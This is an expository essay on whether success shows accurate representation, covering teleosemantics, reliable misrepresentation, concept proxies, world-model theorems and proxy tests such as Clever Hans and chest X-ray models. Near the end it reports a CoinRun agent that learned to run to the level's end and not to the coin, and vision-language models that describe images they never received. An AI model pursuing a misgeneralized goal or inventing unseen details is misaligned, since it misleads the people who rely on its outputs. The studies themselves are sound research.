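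A state can have the function of being accurate and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose that one rustle in a hundred comes from a predator. Running away uses one unit of the rabbit's energy, and staying put when there is a predator does harm equivalent to losing 1,000 units. The average loss from ignoring a rustle is then ten units, compared with one for running, and running is better whenever the chance of a predator is above one in 1,000. A rabbit with the best policy runs from every rustle, so if its alarm state means "predator here", that state is wrong 99 times in 100.

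Graham describes such detectors as effective but unreliable. They fire almost every time a predator is present, but also often when there is none. He compares them to sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although nearly all fail. The rabbit's survival is therefore evidence that its detector rarely misses a predator, but not that any particular alarm is correct. A tumour classifier would probably also give many false alarms if its developers penalised them much less heavily than missed tumours. Graham thinks most perception is different and helps animals by being reliably accurate.

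Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, finds a different mistake in Burge's argument. He restates the argument as having two premises, that a biological function must be an effect that selection favoured and that a state's accuracy is not such an effect. He accepts the second. He says that selection directly favours a chameleon's skin for matching its surroundings, but acts on a perceptual state only through the behaviour it causes. This difference counts against Graham's comparison with the polar bear's fur.

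Vicente rejects the other premise. He argues that, on Dretske's account, selection gives a state the functions of both causing the useful behaviour and indicating the conditions that make it useful. Likewise, a temperature sensor acquires the function of indicating temperature when someone wires it into a thermostat to control the heating. Indicating is a biological function because selection produced it, even though it is not an effect of the state.

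Burge's argument also conflicts with his own view that simple senses, such as a bacterium's sensitivity to light, have the biological function of carrying information. Carrying information is no more a benefit by itself than accuracy is, so, as Vicente points out, if the argument rules out accuracy as a biological function, it rules out carrying information too.

The dispute is therefore about whether a function must itself be a benefit, or at least an effect. Graham and Vicente can agree with Burge that accuracy is a semantic relation and that errors are sometimes beneficial. Requiring a function to be a benefit or an effect seems too strict, because it would exclude functions that biologists routinely attribute to hearts and senses. But rejecting this requirement shows only that accuracy can be a biological function. Graham concedes that an animal might see accurately and gain nothing from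 it if, for instance, its species had become immobile and fed like a plant.

The case for accuracy has another gap, because it does not separate accuracy from tracking. Graham asks whether you would rather walk towards a cliff guided by accurate or inaccurate representations. Accurate ones are clearly better if the inaccurate ones no longer vary with the position of the edge. But a state could vary with the edge exactly as before and still describe it wrongly, and the walker could be just as safe. Showing that accuracy itself helps would require removing it while leaving the tracking in place.

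### Wrong in the same way every time

A thermostat can control a room's temperature well even if its display always reads five degrees too high. If its owner wants the room at 20 degrees and has learned to set the dial to 25, the heating will go on and off at the right moments for years. The display tracks the temperature perfectly because its error is constant.

Mendelovici calls the mental version of this *reliable misrepresentation*. Her main example is colour. If objects reflect some wavelengths of light more than others but do not have the colours people seem to see on them, then every experience of something as red is mistaken. The experience would still be useful, because the same surfaces would keep producing it, and someone could find their red car in a car park by looking for red. Similarly, if nothing is sweet or bitter, the two experiences can still lead people towards sugar and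 away from many poisons. For such tasks, it is enough that different things produce different states and that the same thing keeps producing the same state.

Reliable misrepresentation is the normal operation of the system, whereas an ordinary illusion is an exception in a system that is usually right. Reliable misrepresentation also differs from a hallucination, which does not recur reliably in response to anything outside the system.

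Mendelovici argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan leave almost no room for reliable misrepresentation, in which a state is wrong in the same way every time. She calls them *tracking theories* because they explain what a state represents by what it detects or corresponds to in certain favoured conditions. In teleosemantics, these are roughly the conditions in which the state helped the animal's ancestors. Suppose a visual state has tracked a way of reflecting light for thousands of generations, to the animals' benefit. Teleosemantics then implies that the state represents that way of reflecting light and is therefore correct whenever it tracks it. The state could become mistaken if the environment changed, but only until selection in the new environment made it represent whatever it now usefully tracked.

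Fodor's ranking of causes has trouble for a different reason. When a state reliably misrepresents something, its strong causal link is to the wrong property. If nothing has ever been red, for example, it is hard to see why the link between reflected light and experiences of red should depend on a link between redness and those experiences.

Mendelovici thinks a theory of content should not settle in advance questions such as whether red things exist. If teleosemantics is true, a person could infer that red things exist or have existed from the fact that their experiences of red have been useful in the right way, without examining the surface of any object.

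In reply, Artiga's *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* describes systematic errors that the theory does allow. Cockroaches have small appendages at the rear that sense moving air. When the air moves fast enough, certain neurons fire and the cockroach runs. Usually there is probably no predator, but the neural state still means "predator", because only real predators made running worthwhile. Similarly, if a toad's visual state means "fly", a toad that grows up in a laboratory and sees only food pellets will be wrong all its life.

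Artiga admits that, under teleosemantics, a state cannot represent one property if a different property explains why selection kept it. He doesn't regard this as an objection, because it merely restates the theory's claim that a state represents whatever explains its selection. He also thinks that if colour experiences turned out never to have tracked anything, we should conclude that they represent nothing and therefore aren't mistaken.

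In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) accepts part of this. She tightens her definition so that a state reliably misrepresents a property only if every attribution of the property made with that state is false. This excludes the cockroach, whose alarm is sometimes right. Her objection concerns what she calls clean cases, in which the state is useful, stable across generations and firmly connected to something in the world, and its only fault is that it is false.

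She also argues that a consequence can count against a theory even if it follows directly from that theory. Suppose someone holds that whatever they imagine is true. It follows that if they imagine rain tomorrow, it will rain, and critics can reasonably reject the theory for that reason. As for colour experiences that represent nothing, she objects that if there were no colours, nobody could think that there were none, because nobody would have a concept of colour.

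The disagreement depends largely on whether there is evidence about what a state represents apart from what it usefully tracks. The thermostat's printed scale shows that "25" is wrong, but neurons and network activations have no such scale. If a state occurs whenever a room is at 20 degrees and always leads to behaviour that suits 20 degrees, a defender of teleosemantics can say that it means 20 degrees. Mendelovici answers that people have some independent access to content, through introspection and through the inferences and behaviour a state leads to. Philosophers rely on this access when they insist that Joan's thought means "there is a cat" and not "there is a cat or a small fox".

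For a network, inferences are the more promising evidence because a researcher can test them without relying on introspection. In Mendelovici's example, people can pick out a dictionary in a dark room by how heavy it feels, but they may wrongly infer that it would be just as hard to lift on the moon. One explanation for both the success and the mistake is that the feeling represents heaviness as a property of the book alone, when it actually tracks a relation between the book and the earth. But the feeling might instead correctly represent the book as heavy here, and the mistake might arise only in the reasoning that follows. Mendelovici presents the first explanation only as a possibility that a theory should leave open.

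If she is right, success supports a claim about tracking but not one about accuracy. An accurate state and a reliably mistaken one can produce the same behaviour in every sorting or recognition task, so success is equally likely with either (a likelihood ratio of 1). Artiga's position allows the stronger inference that a state must have been correct on the occasions that explain why selection kept it. Applied to a network, this would guarantee at most some accuracy during training, and the laboratory toad shows that such accuracy need not continue afterwards.

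### Functional concept proxies

A state can also track the right thing and still fall short of the concept a person would use for the same job. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that this is normal for deep neural networks. A *functional concept proxy* is an internal structure that plays the same causal roles as a concept in a certain set of tasks, but not in every task outside that set. "Proxy" here means an internal stand-in, not an outside quantity such as grass.

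On Boge's modest definition, a concept is a fairly stable representation that its owner can revise, combine with others and apply in new situations. A parrot called Alex could say whether pairs of unfamiliar objects were the same or different in colour or shape, which suggests that he had concepts of colours and shapes that he could contrast and combine. Boge doubts that the networks he discusses have concepts even in this sense. They may lack the links between ideas that let a person use the same concept for many purposes.

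Boge's definition of a concept proxy is easy to satisfy. He allows that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for the concept of a person. He thinks deep networks are special because they develop such proxies during training, without an engineer designing them.

Bau and colleagues (2018), whose work Boge discusses, studied a network that generates pictures. They identified units (single positions in a layer) whose activity matched the places where trees appeared. As they set more of these units to zero, the trees gradually disappeared from the pictures. Within this task, the units did what a concept of a tree does for someone drawing a landscape. Other units produced meaningless marks, such as greyish-violet smudges, and the researchers improved the pictures by switching those units off. Boge takes the smudges as a sign that the network had learned which pixels occur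 together and had no concept of the objects. That conclusion is open to doubt, because a network that represented the objects well could still produce smudges through a fault in the last steps of drawing.

His examples from physics show more clearly how a state can follow a quantity without being a full concept of it. Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict the later positions of a simulated swinging object from its earlier ones, which it had to compress into three numbers. They did not give SciNet the strength of the damping, which slows the motion, or the spring constant, which measures the force pulling the object back. After training, one number followed the damping, another followed the spring constant, and the third hardly changed.

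Chang and colleagues tested whether another network depended on such a quantity. The network had to recognise simulated particle collisions that produced a hypothetical new particle. They reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished these collisions from others. In one version of the simulated physics, the network then did no better than guessing. In the other, it did somewhat better until they also removed information about the directions in which the resulting particles flew off.

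Both networks seem to have used the quantities a physicist would use. Boge nevertheless finds it implausible that the collision network had the concept of mass, since it had no concept of particles colliding or decaying. It would fail at any task that required connecting mass to those processes. On his view, a network that does well on a set of tasks probably has states that play the required roles in those tasks, and one of those states may track its quantity very precisely. But this success doesn't show how well the network would do on a task that uses the same concept differently.

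### The Actually Smart Hans Problem

The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people, and researchers use his name for networks that succeed through cues that fail elsewhere. Boge describes the opposite case, which he calls the *Actually Smart Hans Problem*. A network might succeed by following a real regularity that holds across large bodies of data and predicts new cases well, but scientists would be unable to say what it was because people have no concept for it.

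In January 2020, a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, wrote that DeepMind's program AlphaFold had improved predictions of protein structure without directly increasing understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. Later that year, AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold2, was as accurate as laboratory measurements on about two-thirds of the proteins in an international test. Knowing how they had built the program did not tell its engineers which regularities it had learned.

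Examining the network's internal states may not help much. Iten and colleagues could interpret SciNet's three numbers because they already knew the equation for the motion and could plot the numbers against its constants. If one of the numbers had tracked a quantity that nobody had named, they would have had nothing to plot it against. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the state was meaningless or that the network relied on an accident of the data. Ilyas and colleagues, whom Boge cites, found that image classifiers use features that hold across a wide range of images but that tiny changes can destroy. These features can be good predictors even though they look like accidents to a person.

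Boge presents the problem as likely but not inevitable, and he expects methods for interpreting networks to solve part of it. He also thinks the problem would be easier to solve if networks had real concepts, because they could then explain their findings to people. A language model can already give an explanation in words, but researchers would still have to check whether the explanation matches the states that produced the answer.

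The problem also limits what a tester can conclude when a system succeeds in many different places. Suppose a network predicts from scans which patients will develop a disease, and does so equally well in every hospital that tries it. The network probably doesn't rely on the markings of one hospital's scanner. It may have found an early sign of the disease that no doctor has described, or it may instead be estimating the patients' age, if older patients are more likely to develop the disease everywhere. Doctors can test for age by comparing patients born in the same year. If the network still does well, it uses something besides age, but the doctors won't yet know what.

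## Mathematical results on when success requires an accurate internal model

Burge's argument that accuracy is not a biological function concerned what natural selection favours in principle. Mathematicians can ask the narrower question of whether every system that succeeds, under a precise definition of success, must carry certain information about the world. Some theorems suggest that it need not and others that it must, but most of the apparent conflict comes from their different assumptions about the tasks.

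### Fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer desktop, which help people use the machine without showing them what happens inside it. According to his *interface theory of perception*, evolution has given animals a useful interface that hides the real structure of the world. Much of the mathematical support comes from *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, in which Prakash, Stephens and colleagues compare two strategies for choosing a territory.

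Animals with the "Truth" strategy and animals with the "Fitness-only" strategy have the same senses. Both know how probable each state of the world is, given what they sense, and how much each state is worth to them. A Truth animal finds the most probable state of each territory and picks the territory where that state has the highest payoff. A Fitness-only animal averages each territory's payoff over all its possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the territory with the highest average.

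The payoff from a resource often peaks at a middle amount. For example, an animal can die of thirst with too little water or drown in too much. Suppose a territory holds 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of water, worth 0, 8, 10, 8 and 0 points. The animal's senses give only two readings, "low" for 0 or 1 unit and "high" for 2 or more.

| Reading | Possible amounts of water | Payoff of the most probable amount | Average payoff |
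|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 units (10%), 1 unit (90%) | 8 | 7.2 |
| High | 2 units (40%), 3 units (25%), 4 units (35%) | 10 | 6.0 |

When offered one territory of each kind, the Truth animal takes the "high" one because its best guess is that the territory holds two units, the ideal amount. It earns 6 points on average, while the Fitness-only animal takes the "low" one and earns 7.2.

The fitness-only strategy never does worse on average, because by definition it picks the option with the highest average fitness. It does better whenever the most probable state is a poor guide to that average. A strategy that does better than its rival against opponents of both types eventually takes over an infinitely large population. The published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* adds that the advantage grows with the size of the perceptual space, the set of percepts available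 to the animal.

However, the Truth animal loses because it ignores the 35% chance that a "high" territory is flooded, not because its information is accurate. An animal that used all the probabilities to work out the average payoff would make the same choices as the Fitness-only animal. Animals could also evolve a preference for "low" over "high" without calculating payoffs at all. The theorem therefore shows that an animal can choose well without a best guess about the world, but not that accurate probabilities would be a handicap.

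*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) proves that payoffs for a single task rarely preserve features of the world such as the order of quantities, and that the probability that they do approaches zero as the number of possible states grows. For example, of the 120 ways to rank five quantities by payoff, only two keep the quantities in order, one ascending and one descending. With ten quantities, it is two in about 3.6 million. These counts give probabilities only if every ranking is equally likely, and real payoffs aren't random in this way. One unit of water and two units usually have similar effects, so counting rankings is little help in estimating how often payoffs in nature follow the order of the quantities.

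### One perceptual system with many goals

Suppose evolution gives the animal three percepts that match the payoffs perfectly: "bad" for 0 or 4 units of water, "good" for 1 or 3, and "best" for 2. These are ideal for choosing where to live. But an animal already in a "bad" territory needs to know whether to look for more water or less, and its percept is the same in a drought as in a flood. Anderson made this objection to Hoffman's theory in 2015. Berke and colleagues later ran evolutionary simulations in which animals had several goals but only one perceptual system, and the fittest were those that perceived the world accurately.

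Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, supplies a proof to go with the simulations. He assumes that an animal's encoding, which assigns a percept to each state of the world, stays fixed across tasks, while its responses to the percepts can vary. Each task f gives every state w a value f(w), which the animal has to estimate from its percept. The distance between two states depends on how differently the tasks value them:

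σ²(w₁, w₂) = the average over tasks of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²

An encoding that gives two states the same percept causes errors that no choice of response can remove, unless the distance between the states is zero. The animal's average squared error is therefore zero exactly when its encoding gives the same percept only to states at distance zero from each other. Dalla Riva calls such an encoding *ecologically veridical*.

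In the water example, suppose the five amounts are equally common, and the animal must estimate the payoff half the time and the amount of water the other half. Zero and four units have the same payoff but differ by four in amount, so the distance between them is (0 + 16)/2 = 8. The distance between one and three units is 2. When payoff is the only task, the three percepts cause no error. With both tasks, their average squared error is 1.0, of which 0.8 comes from merging zero with four and 0.2 from merging one with three. Five separate percepts would reduce the error to zero.

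The three percepts are a *coarsening*, a description that lumps together situations the target keeps apart. An animal with only one task can use a coarsening without hurting its performance, but new tasks can add to the distinctions it needs and never remove any. Hoffman's result is the special case of a single task. If the animal has too few percepts for all the distinctions, the best encoding keeps those that matter most to its frequent or important tasks. The argument depends on the encoding being fixed, because an animal that could rebuild its perceptual system for each new goal could have a separate interface for each.

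"Veridical" also means less here than it usually does. Dalla Riva proves that the error is the same however the percepts are labelled. For example, swapping the percepts for zero and four units changes nothing if the animal also swaps its responses. His theorem therefore supports a claim about tracking, but it doesn't rule out the reliable misrepresentation that Mendelovici describes.

*Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (Martínez, 2019) raises a different objection, that Hoffman's reasoning works only for agents that receive very limited information from the world, such as those that respond to a single cue. An agent that combines several sources of information may have to work out the objective facts before it can tell what is useful. For example, four units of water might be right for a herd of eight but far too much for a herd of two. Sensing the water only as "good" or "bad"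 would then be little help. The animal needs to sense the amount of water and the size of the herd separately.

### The same answers from different states

A task that requires a system to carry some information may leave the rest of its internal state almost unconstrained. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) studied this in two-layer linear networks, which researchers can analyse exactly because each layer computes only weighted sums. They found that two networks can compute the same function with dissimilar representations, and that networks with similar representations can compute different functions.

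Suppose a network receives two unrelated numbers, t and u, and must output t. One network turns them into the activations (t, 0), while a second turns them into (t, 10u) and gives the second activation a weight of zero. The two networks produce the same output for every input, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them. But inputs have similar activations in the first network when their values of t are close, and in the second mostly when their values of u are close. A third network could have the same activations as the second and output u instead.

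Braun and colleagues also found that networks have much less of this freedom if they must be robust to noise in their weights. Suppose noise changes the weight on the second activation from 0 to 0.1. The cluttered network's output becomes t + u, while the lean network's output stays at t. Robustness to such noise therefore favors dropping u. If two trained networks have similar representations, the cause may be a requirement like this rather than the task itself.

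Models with nearly identical outputs can differ internally in another way. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) concerns models that turn an internal vector into a probability for each label. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities and have a varied enough set of labels, each model's vectors are a linear transformation of the other's. If the probabilities are only very close, the vectors may not be related in this way, even approximately.

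Two hypothetical networks each compute a number z from a photograph and give "cow" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When the photograph contains grass, z is higher in one network, Grass-up, and lower in the other, Grass-down.

| Photograph | z in Grass-up | z in Grass-down |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 100 | 10 |
| Cow on a beach | 10 | 100 |
| Empty meadow | −10 | −100 |
| Empty beach | −100 | −10 |

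Both networks give the correct label a probability of at least 0.9999 on every photograph. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, averages about 0.002. But the correlation between the two columns is only 0.2, and adding grass to a scene raises z by 90 in one network and lowers it by 90 in the other. Doubling every z reduces the divergence to about 0.0000002 and leaves the correlation unchanged. The proof in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* similarly uses a scale factor to push the probability of the favoured label towards 1 in both models until the divergence vanishes.

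Both networks give the right answer even for cows on beaches and for empty meadows. The results show that nearly perfect agreement in the answers doesn't determine what else affects the state, or even in which direction. They don't show that either network has missed the target, because the sign of z tracks whether a cow is present in both networks.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The main positive results concern agents, systems that choose actions to reach goals. An influential early attempt was Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often take to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues object in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller responds deterministically. A controller can meet that condition by always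 taking the same action.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of its environment if the agent has low *regret* across a large enough set of changes to how that environment works. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible result. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.

In a simplified example, an agent's choices reveal how often a cause produces its effect. A running sprinkler wets a lawn with probability p, and nothing else normally wets it. A tester sets the share of the time that the sprinkler runs, q, and tells the agent, which then bets on whether the lawn is wet. The best policy is to bet on "wet" when q × p is more than one half, so if an agent following it switches from "dry" to "wet" at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. The tester can also check whether the agent distinguishes causes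 from correlations by wetting the lawn with a hose. An agent that has learned only that sprinklers and wet lawns go together will bet that the sprinkler is on, and will lose money.

Richens and colleagues instead keep the environment the same and vary the goals. They assume a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* n is the number of steps in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem concerns P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of this probability, with an error of at most

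|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, a tester gives the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 80% of pushes. The tester asks it either to press the left button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to press the right button and then have it open more than k times. When k is 7, the right option is better and succeeds 68% of the time. When k is 8, the left option is better and succeeds 62% of the time. A perfect agent therefore switches buttons at k = 8, and from this the tester estimates that the door opens on 8/10 of pushes.

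The guarantee is much tighter when the agent can handle deeper goals. With P = 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.2, the error could be as large as 0.63 at depth 2, a bound that is almost useless. At depth 101, which allows for fifty pushes, the error is at most 0.063. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would have the same bound if it could handle goals of depth 801.

Success at immediate goals, by contrast, gives no useful information about any of these probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. A robot that has to open the door with its next action needs to know only that pushing works better than pulling. It would push whether the success rates were 80% for pushing and 50% for pulling, or 8% and 5%.

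The theorem requires the agent to do reasonably well at every goal, which is demanding, although the proof uses only a small set of goals. Richens and colleagues tested agents that didn't meet this requirement in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the models recovered from their choices were fairly accurate on average, and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

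Handling new goals requires less causal knowledge than handling a changed environment. If two parts of the state always change together, an agent can use the transition probabilities to plan for any goal without knowing whether one part affects the other. It may need to know this once someone interferes with one of the parts.

### Whether the agent consults the model

The "world model" in this theorem is a set of probabilities that a tester can calculate from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes the model, and that they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan.

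The robot at the sticky door might use a lookup table to choose the right-hand button when k is between 0 and 7 and the left-hand button when k is 8, 9 or 10. A tester can work out from this table that the door opens about 80% of the time, but no entry in the table represents that estimate, and the robot never uses one. The tester gets the estimate by comparing the robot's choices across many goals, so it need not be present in the robot's activations while it pursues any one goal.

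A table covering every goal would be impossibly large, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real system that handled them all would probably need something more compact, such as a reusable estimate for each action. That seems a good reason to look for an internal model in capable agents, but it depends on memory being limited, which the theorem doesn't assume.

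*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between two options would achieve at least half of the best success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The guarantee is also looser. For the sticky door, with the same failure rate of 0.2 and goals of depth 101, the maximum error rises from 0.063 to about 0.11. For agents that don't randomise, the paper shows that much simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences of steps.

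Cifuentes then extends the theorem to agents that can only partly observe their state, and even to agents that observe nothing useful. This extension is less impressive than it sounds, because an optimal agent in his proof makes one informed choice, at the first step, and then moves at random. With no time limit, it will eventually reach the door as often as the goal requires, and it can achieve the goal without knowing that it has. He points out that the result could fail if agents were penalized for being slow, or if the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state. If every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal at such goals even though its choices carried no information about the transition probabilities.

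### Memory and average scores

People usually judge systems by their average score, not their worst result. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves results for average regret, and these results also apply to an agent's memory. His agents bet on whether an event will follow a given series of actions.

Suppose a robot must bet on whether a door will open. The door looks the same whether or not the robot saw someone lock it, but it opens with probability 0.1 if the robot did and 0.9 if not. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way in both, and it will win half its bets when the cases are equally common. The best possible rate is 0.9, so its regret, the fraction by which it falls short of that rate, is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. Any agent with lower regret on these bets must have a memory that distinguishes the two cases.

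Nayebi's result comes closer to showing that the agent uses an internal state, because Nayebi defines the memory as whatever the agent's bets depend on. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also studies memory. Its agent sees only its own history, so its memory must hold anything it needs to know about the environment. In the theorems of Richens and his co-authors, the agent is told which task or environment it faces.

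An agent's memory only needs to distinguish situations that call for different bets. An event with a probability of 0.6 calls for the same bet as one with a probability of 0.9, and Nayebi proves that even perfect betting does not generally reveal the probabilities. To recover them, a tester can offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then repeat this with different lotteries. If the agent chooses perfectly each time across ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most about 0.05.

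Some questions can't be answered even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. A robot might know that pushing opens a door 80% of the time and pulling opens it 50% of the time, but it can't work out from these figures whether pulling would have worked on an occasion when pushing failed.

Nayebi also proves that two agents' memories must match, apart from the labels, if their regret on the same bets approaches zero and neither keeps distinctions the bets don't need. Braun and colleagues' findings are compatible with this, because the cluttered network keeps u, which has no effect on its output, and so doesn't meet the second condition.

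In Nayebi's theorem, the regret from missing a distinction is proportional to the share of the test that depends on it. Suppose only one bet in fifty depends on whether someone has locked the door. A robot that always forgets this but gets everything else right would have a regret of about 0.009, and its score would be within 1% of the best possible. Similarly, the grass detector scores 98% on a test with few cows on beaches and few empty meadows.

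## Tests on cases where target and proxy disagree

An average score can hide reliance on a proxy, so a tester may look for or construct more cases where the target and proxy disagree, like the cows on beaches and the empty meadows among the 1,000 photographs. Psychologists used this method long before neural networks existed, most famously to test a horse called Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Hans, who answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed to read, add, spell and know the calendar. But when the questioner knew the answer, Hans could have tapped the right number either by working it out or by following cues from the questioner. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he separated these explanations by asking questions whose answers nobody present knew.

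To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man heard the other's number, so only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated the test with both men knowing the answer.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
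| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans evidently needed something from the questioner, but these results don't show what. Von Osten believed the horse could hear him silently thinking the question. Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort can't explain the difference.

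An earlier test with smaller blinders shows how poor controls can hide reliance on a proxy. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see. On that count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing anyone, which would suggest that he relied little on sight.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner involuntarily jerked his head slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. A horse that waits for this jerk should tap too many times when the questioner doesn't know the right number. In one series that Pfungst reports, Hans tapped 14 times for an 8, 8 for a 4, 9 for a 7, 17 for a 10 and 9 for a 3. The direction of these errors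 is better evidence for this cue than the low score alone.

### Chest X-rays

A network that reads X-rays can pick up cues such as signs of which hospital took the picture. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested pneumonia detectors across hospital systems, using 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions. The detectors worked better at some hospitals than at others. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* cites the study as evidence that a hospital's identity can become a strong confounder, a factor associated with the disease in the data.

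Suppose 30% of one hospital's radiographs show pneumonia and only 1% of another's do, and a tester pools equal numbers from each. A network that recognises only the hospital would have an AUROC of about 0.78 on the pooled radiographs. Within either hospital its AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance, so comparing patients from the same hospital exposes the proxy.

Systems for detecting COVID-19 had the same problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that they relied on confounders instead of signs of illness and failed in new hospitals, according to the review *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*. But performance may drop at a new hospital either because the system relied on a cue that is missing there or because the new images are harder to read.

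More recent systems take a written question along with an image, so the question can also serve as a proxy. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual scores on average, often describing details of pictures they had never received. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

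The text-only model's success shows that a system can pass this benchmark without the image, but it doesn't show that a system given the image doesn't use it. A more direct test of whether it does is to change the image and keep the question the same.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether a radiograph showed a particular finding. They replaced each radiograph with one from another patient. Some replacements came from patients with the same status for that finding, so the right answer stayed the same, while others reversed the right answer. A system that follows the finding should keep its answer after the first kind of swap and change it after the second.

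LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% of its correct answers when the right answer was reversed and 14% when it was not, so its changes depended little on the finding. Four other systems responded to the finding. Among those that also read the question, Gemma-4-26B did best. It kept 78% of its correct answers when the right answer stayed the same and changed 54% when it was reversed.

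An unbiased system that judged only the radiograph would be right about equally often after either swap, even if it read radiographs badly. The gap between 78% and 54% therefore suggests that Gemma's answers also depended on the name of the finding or on a general bias towards "yes" or "no".

The benchmark score shows little about whether a system uses the images. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no images, got 55% of all the questions right, compared with 48% for LLaVA-Med and 47% for Mistral. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it got 92% right and beat Gemma, although a system that always said "yes" would have got 100%. Lotfinia and colleagues then looked only at questions that needed the image and averaged each system's success rates on present and absent findings. By that measure, MedGemma-27B-text scored 53%, close to the 50% a system would get by always giving the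 same answer, while Gemma scored 63%.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns from numerical rewards for the results of its actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for getting the coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level, so heading for the end of the level earned the same reward as heading for the coin.

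When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, so the new levels had not simply confused it. This failure is easier to interpret than a low score at a new hospital, because the agent kept its skill but not its apparent goal of getting the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Those levels allowed the training algorithm to distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end of the level, as a tester can with disagreement cases.

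### Models trained to predict their own success

A language model can estimate its chance of being right. The target of that estimate is whether the answer is correct, but the estimate may instead track a proxy, such as how strongly the model favours one answer over the others. On subjects the model has learned well, the answers it strongly favours are usually right, so the target and proxy mostly agree. They disagree when the model strongly favours a wrong answer, which is also when a warning would be most useful.

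Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten language models to predict their own chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly before they answered it. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine), and a set of arithmetic questions the researchers generated. Two of these sources had both four-option and ten-option versions, which made five sets of questions. The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could read off the probability of each option. A model's chance of being correct is the probability it gives to the correct option.

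The researchers added a small number of adjustable weights to each model and a readout that turned its final activations into a number between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared difference between that number and the original model's chance of being correct. They held back whole topics for testing. For example, the medical training questions included none about ophthalmology, physiology or skin. In arithmetic, the held-out topic was multiplication by a single digit, which is similar to the addition, subtraction and harder multiplication used in training.

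Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of success as a percentage. Averaged over models and sets of questions, the correlation between the stated and actual chances was 0.04. After training, the correlation for the readout was 0.73. The first figure comes from a written percentage and the second from a readout, so they aren't quite comparable, but the improvement held for every model and set of questions.

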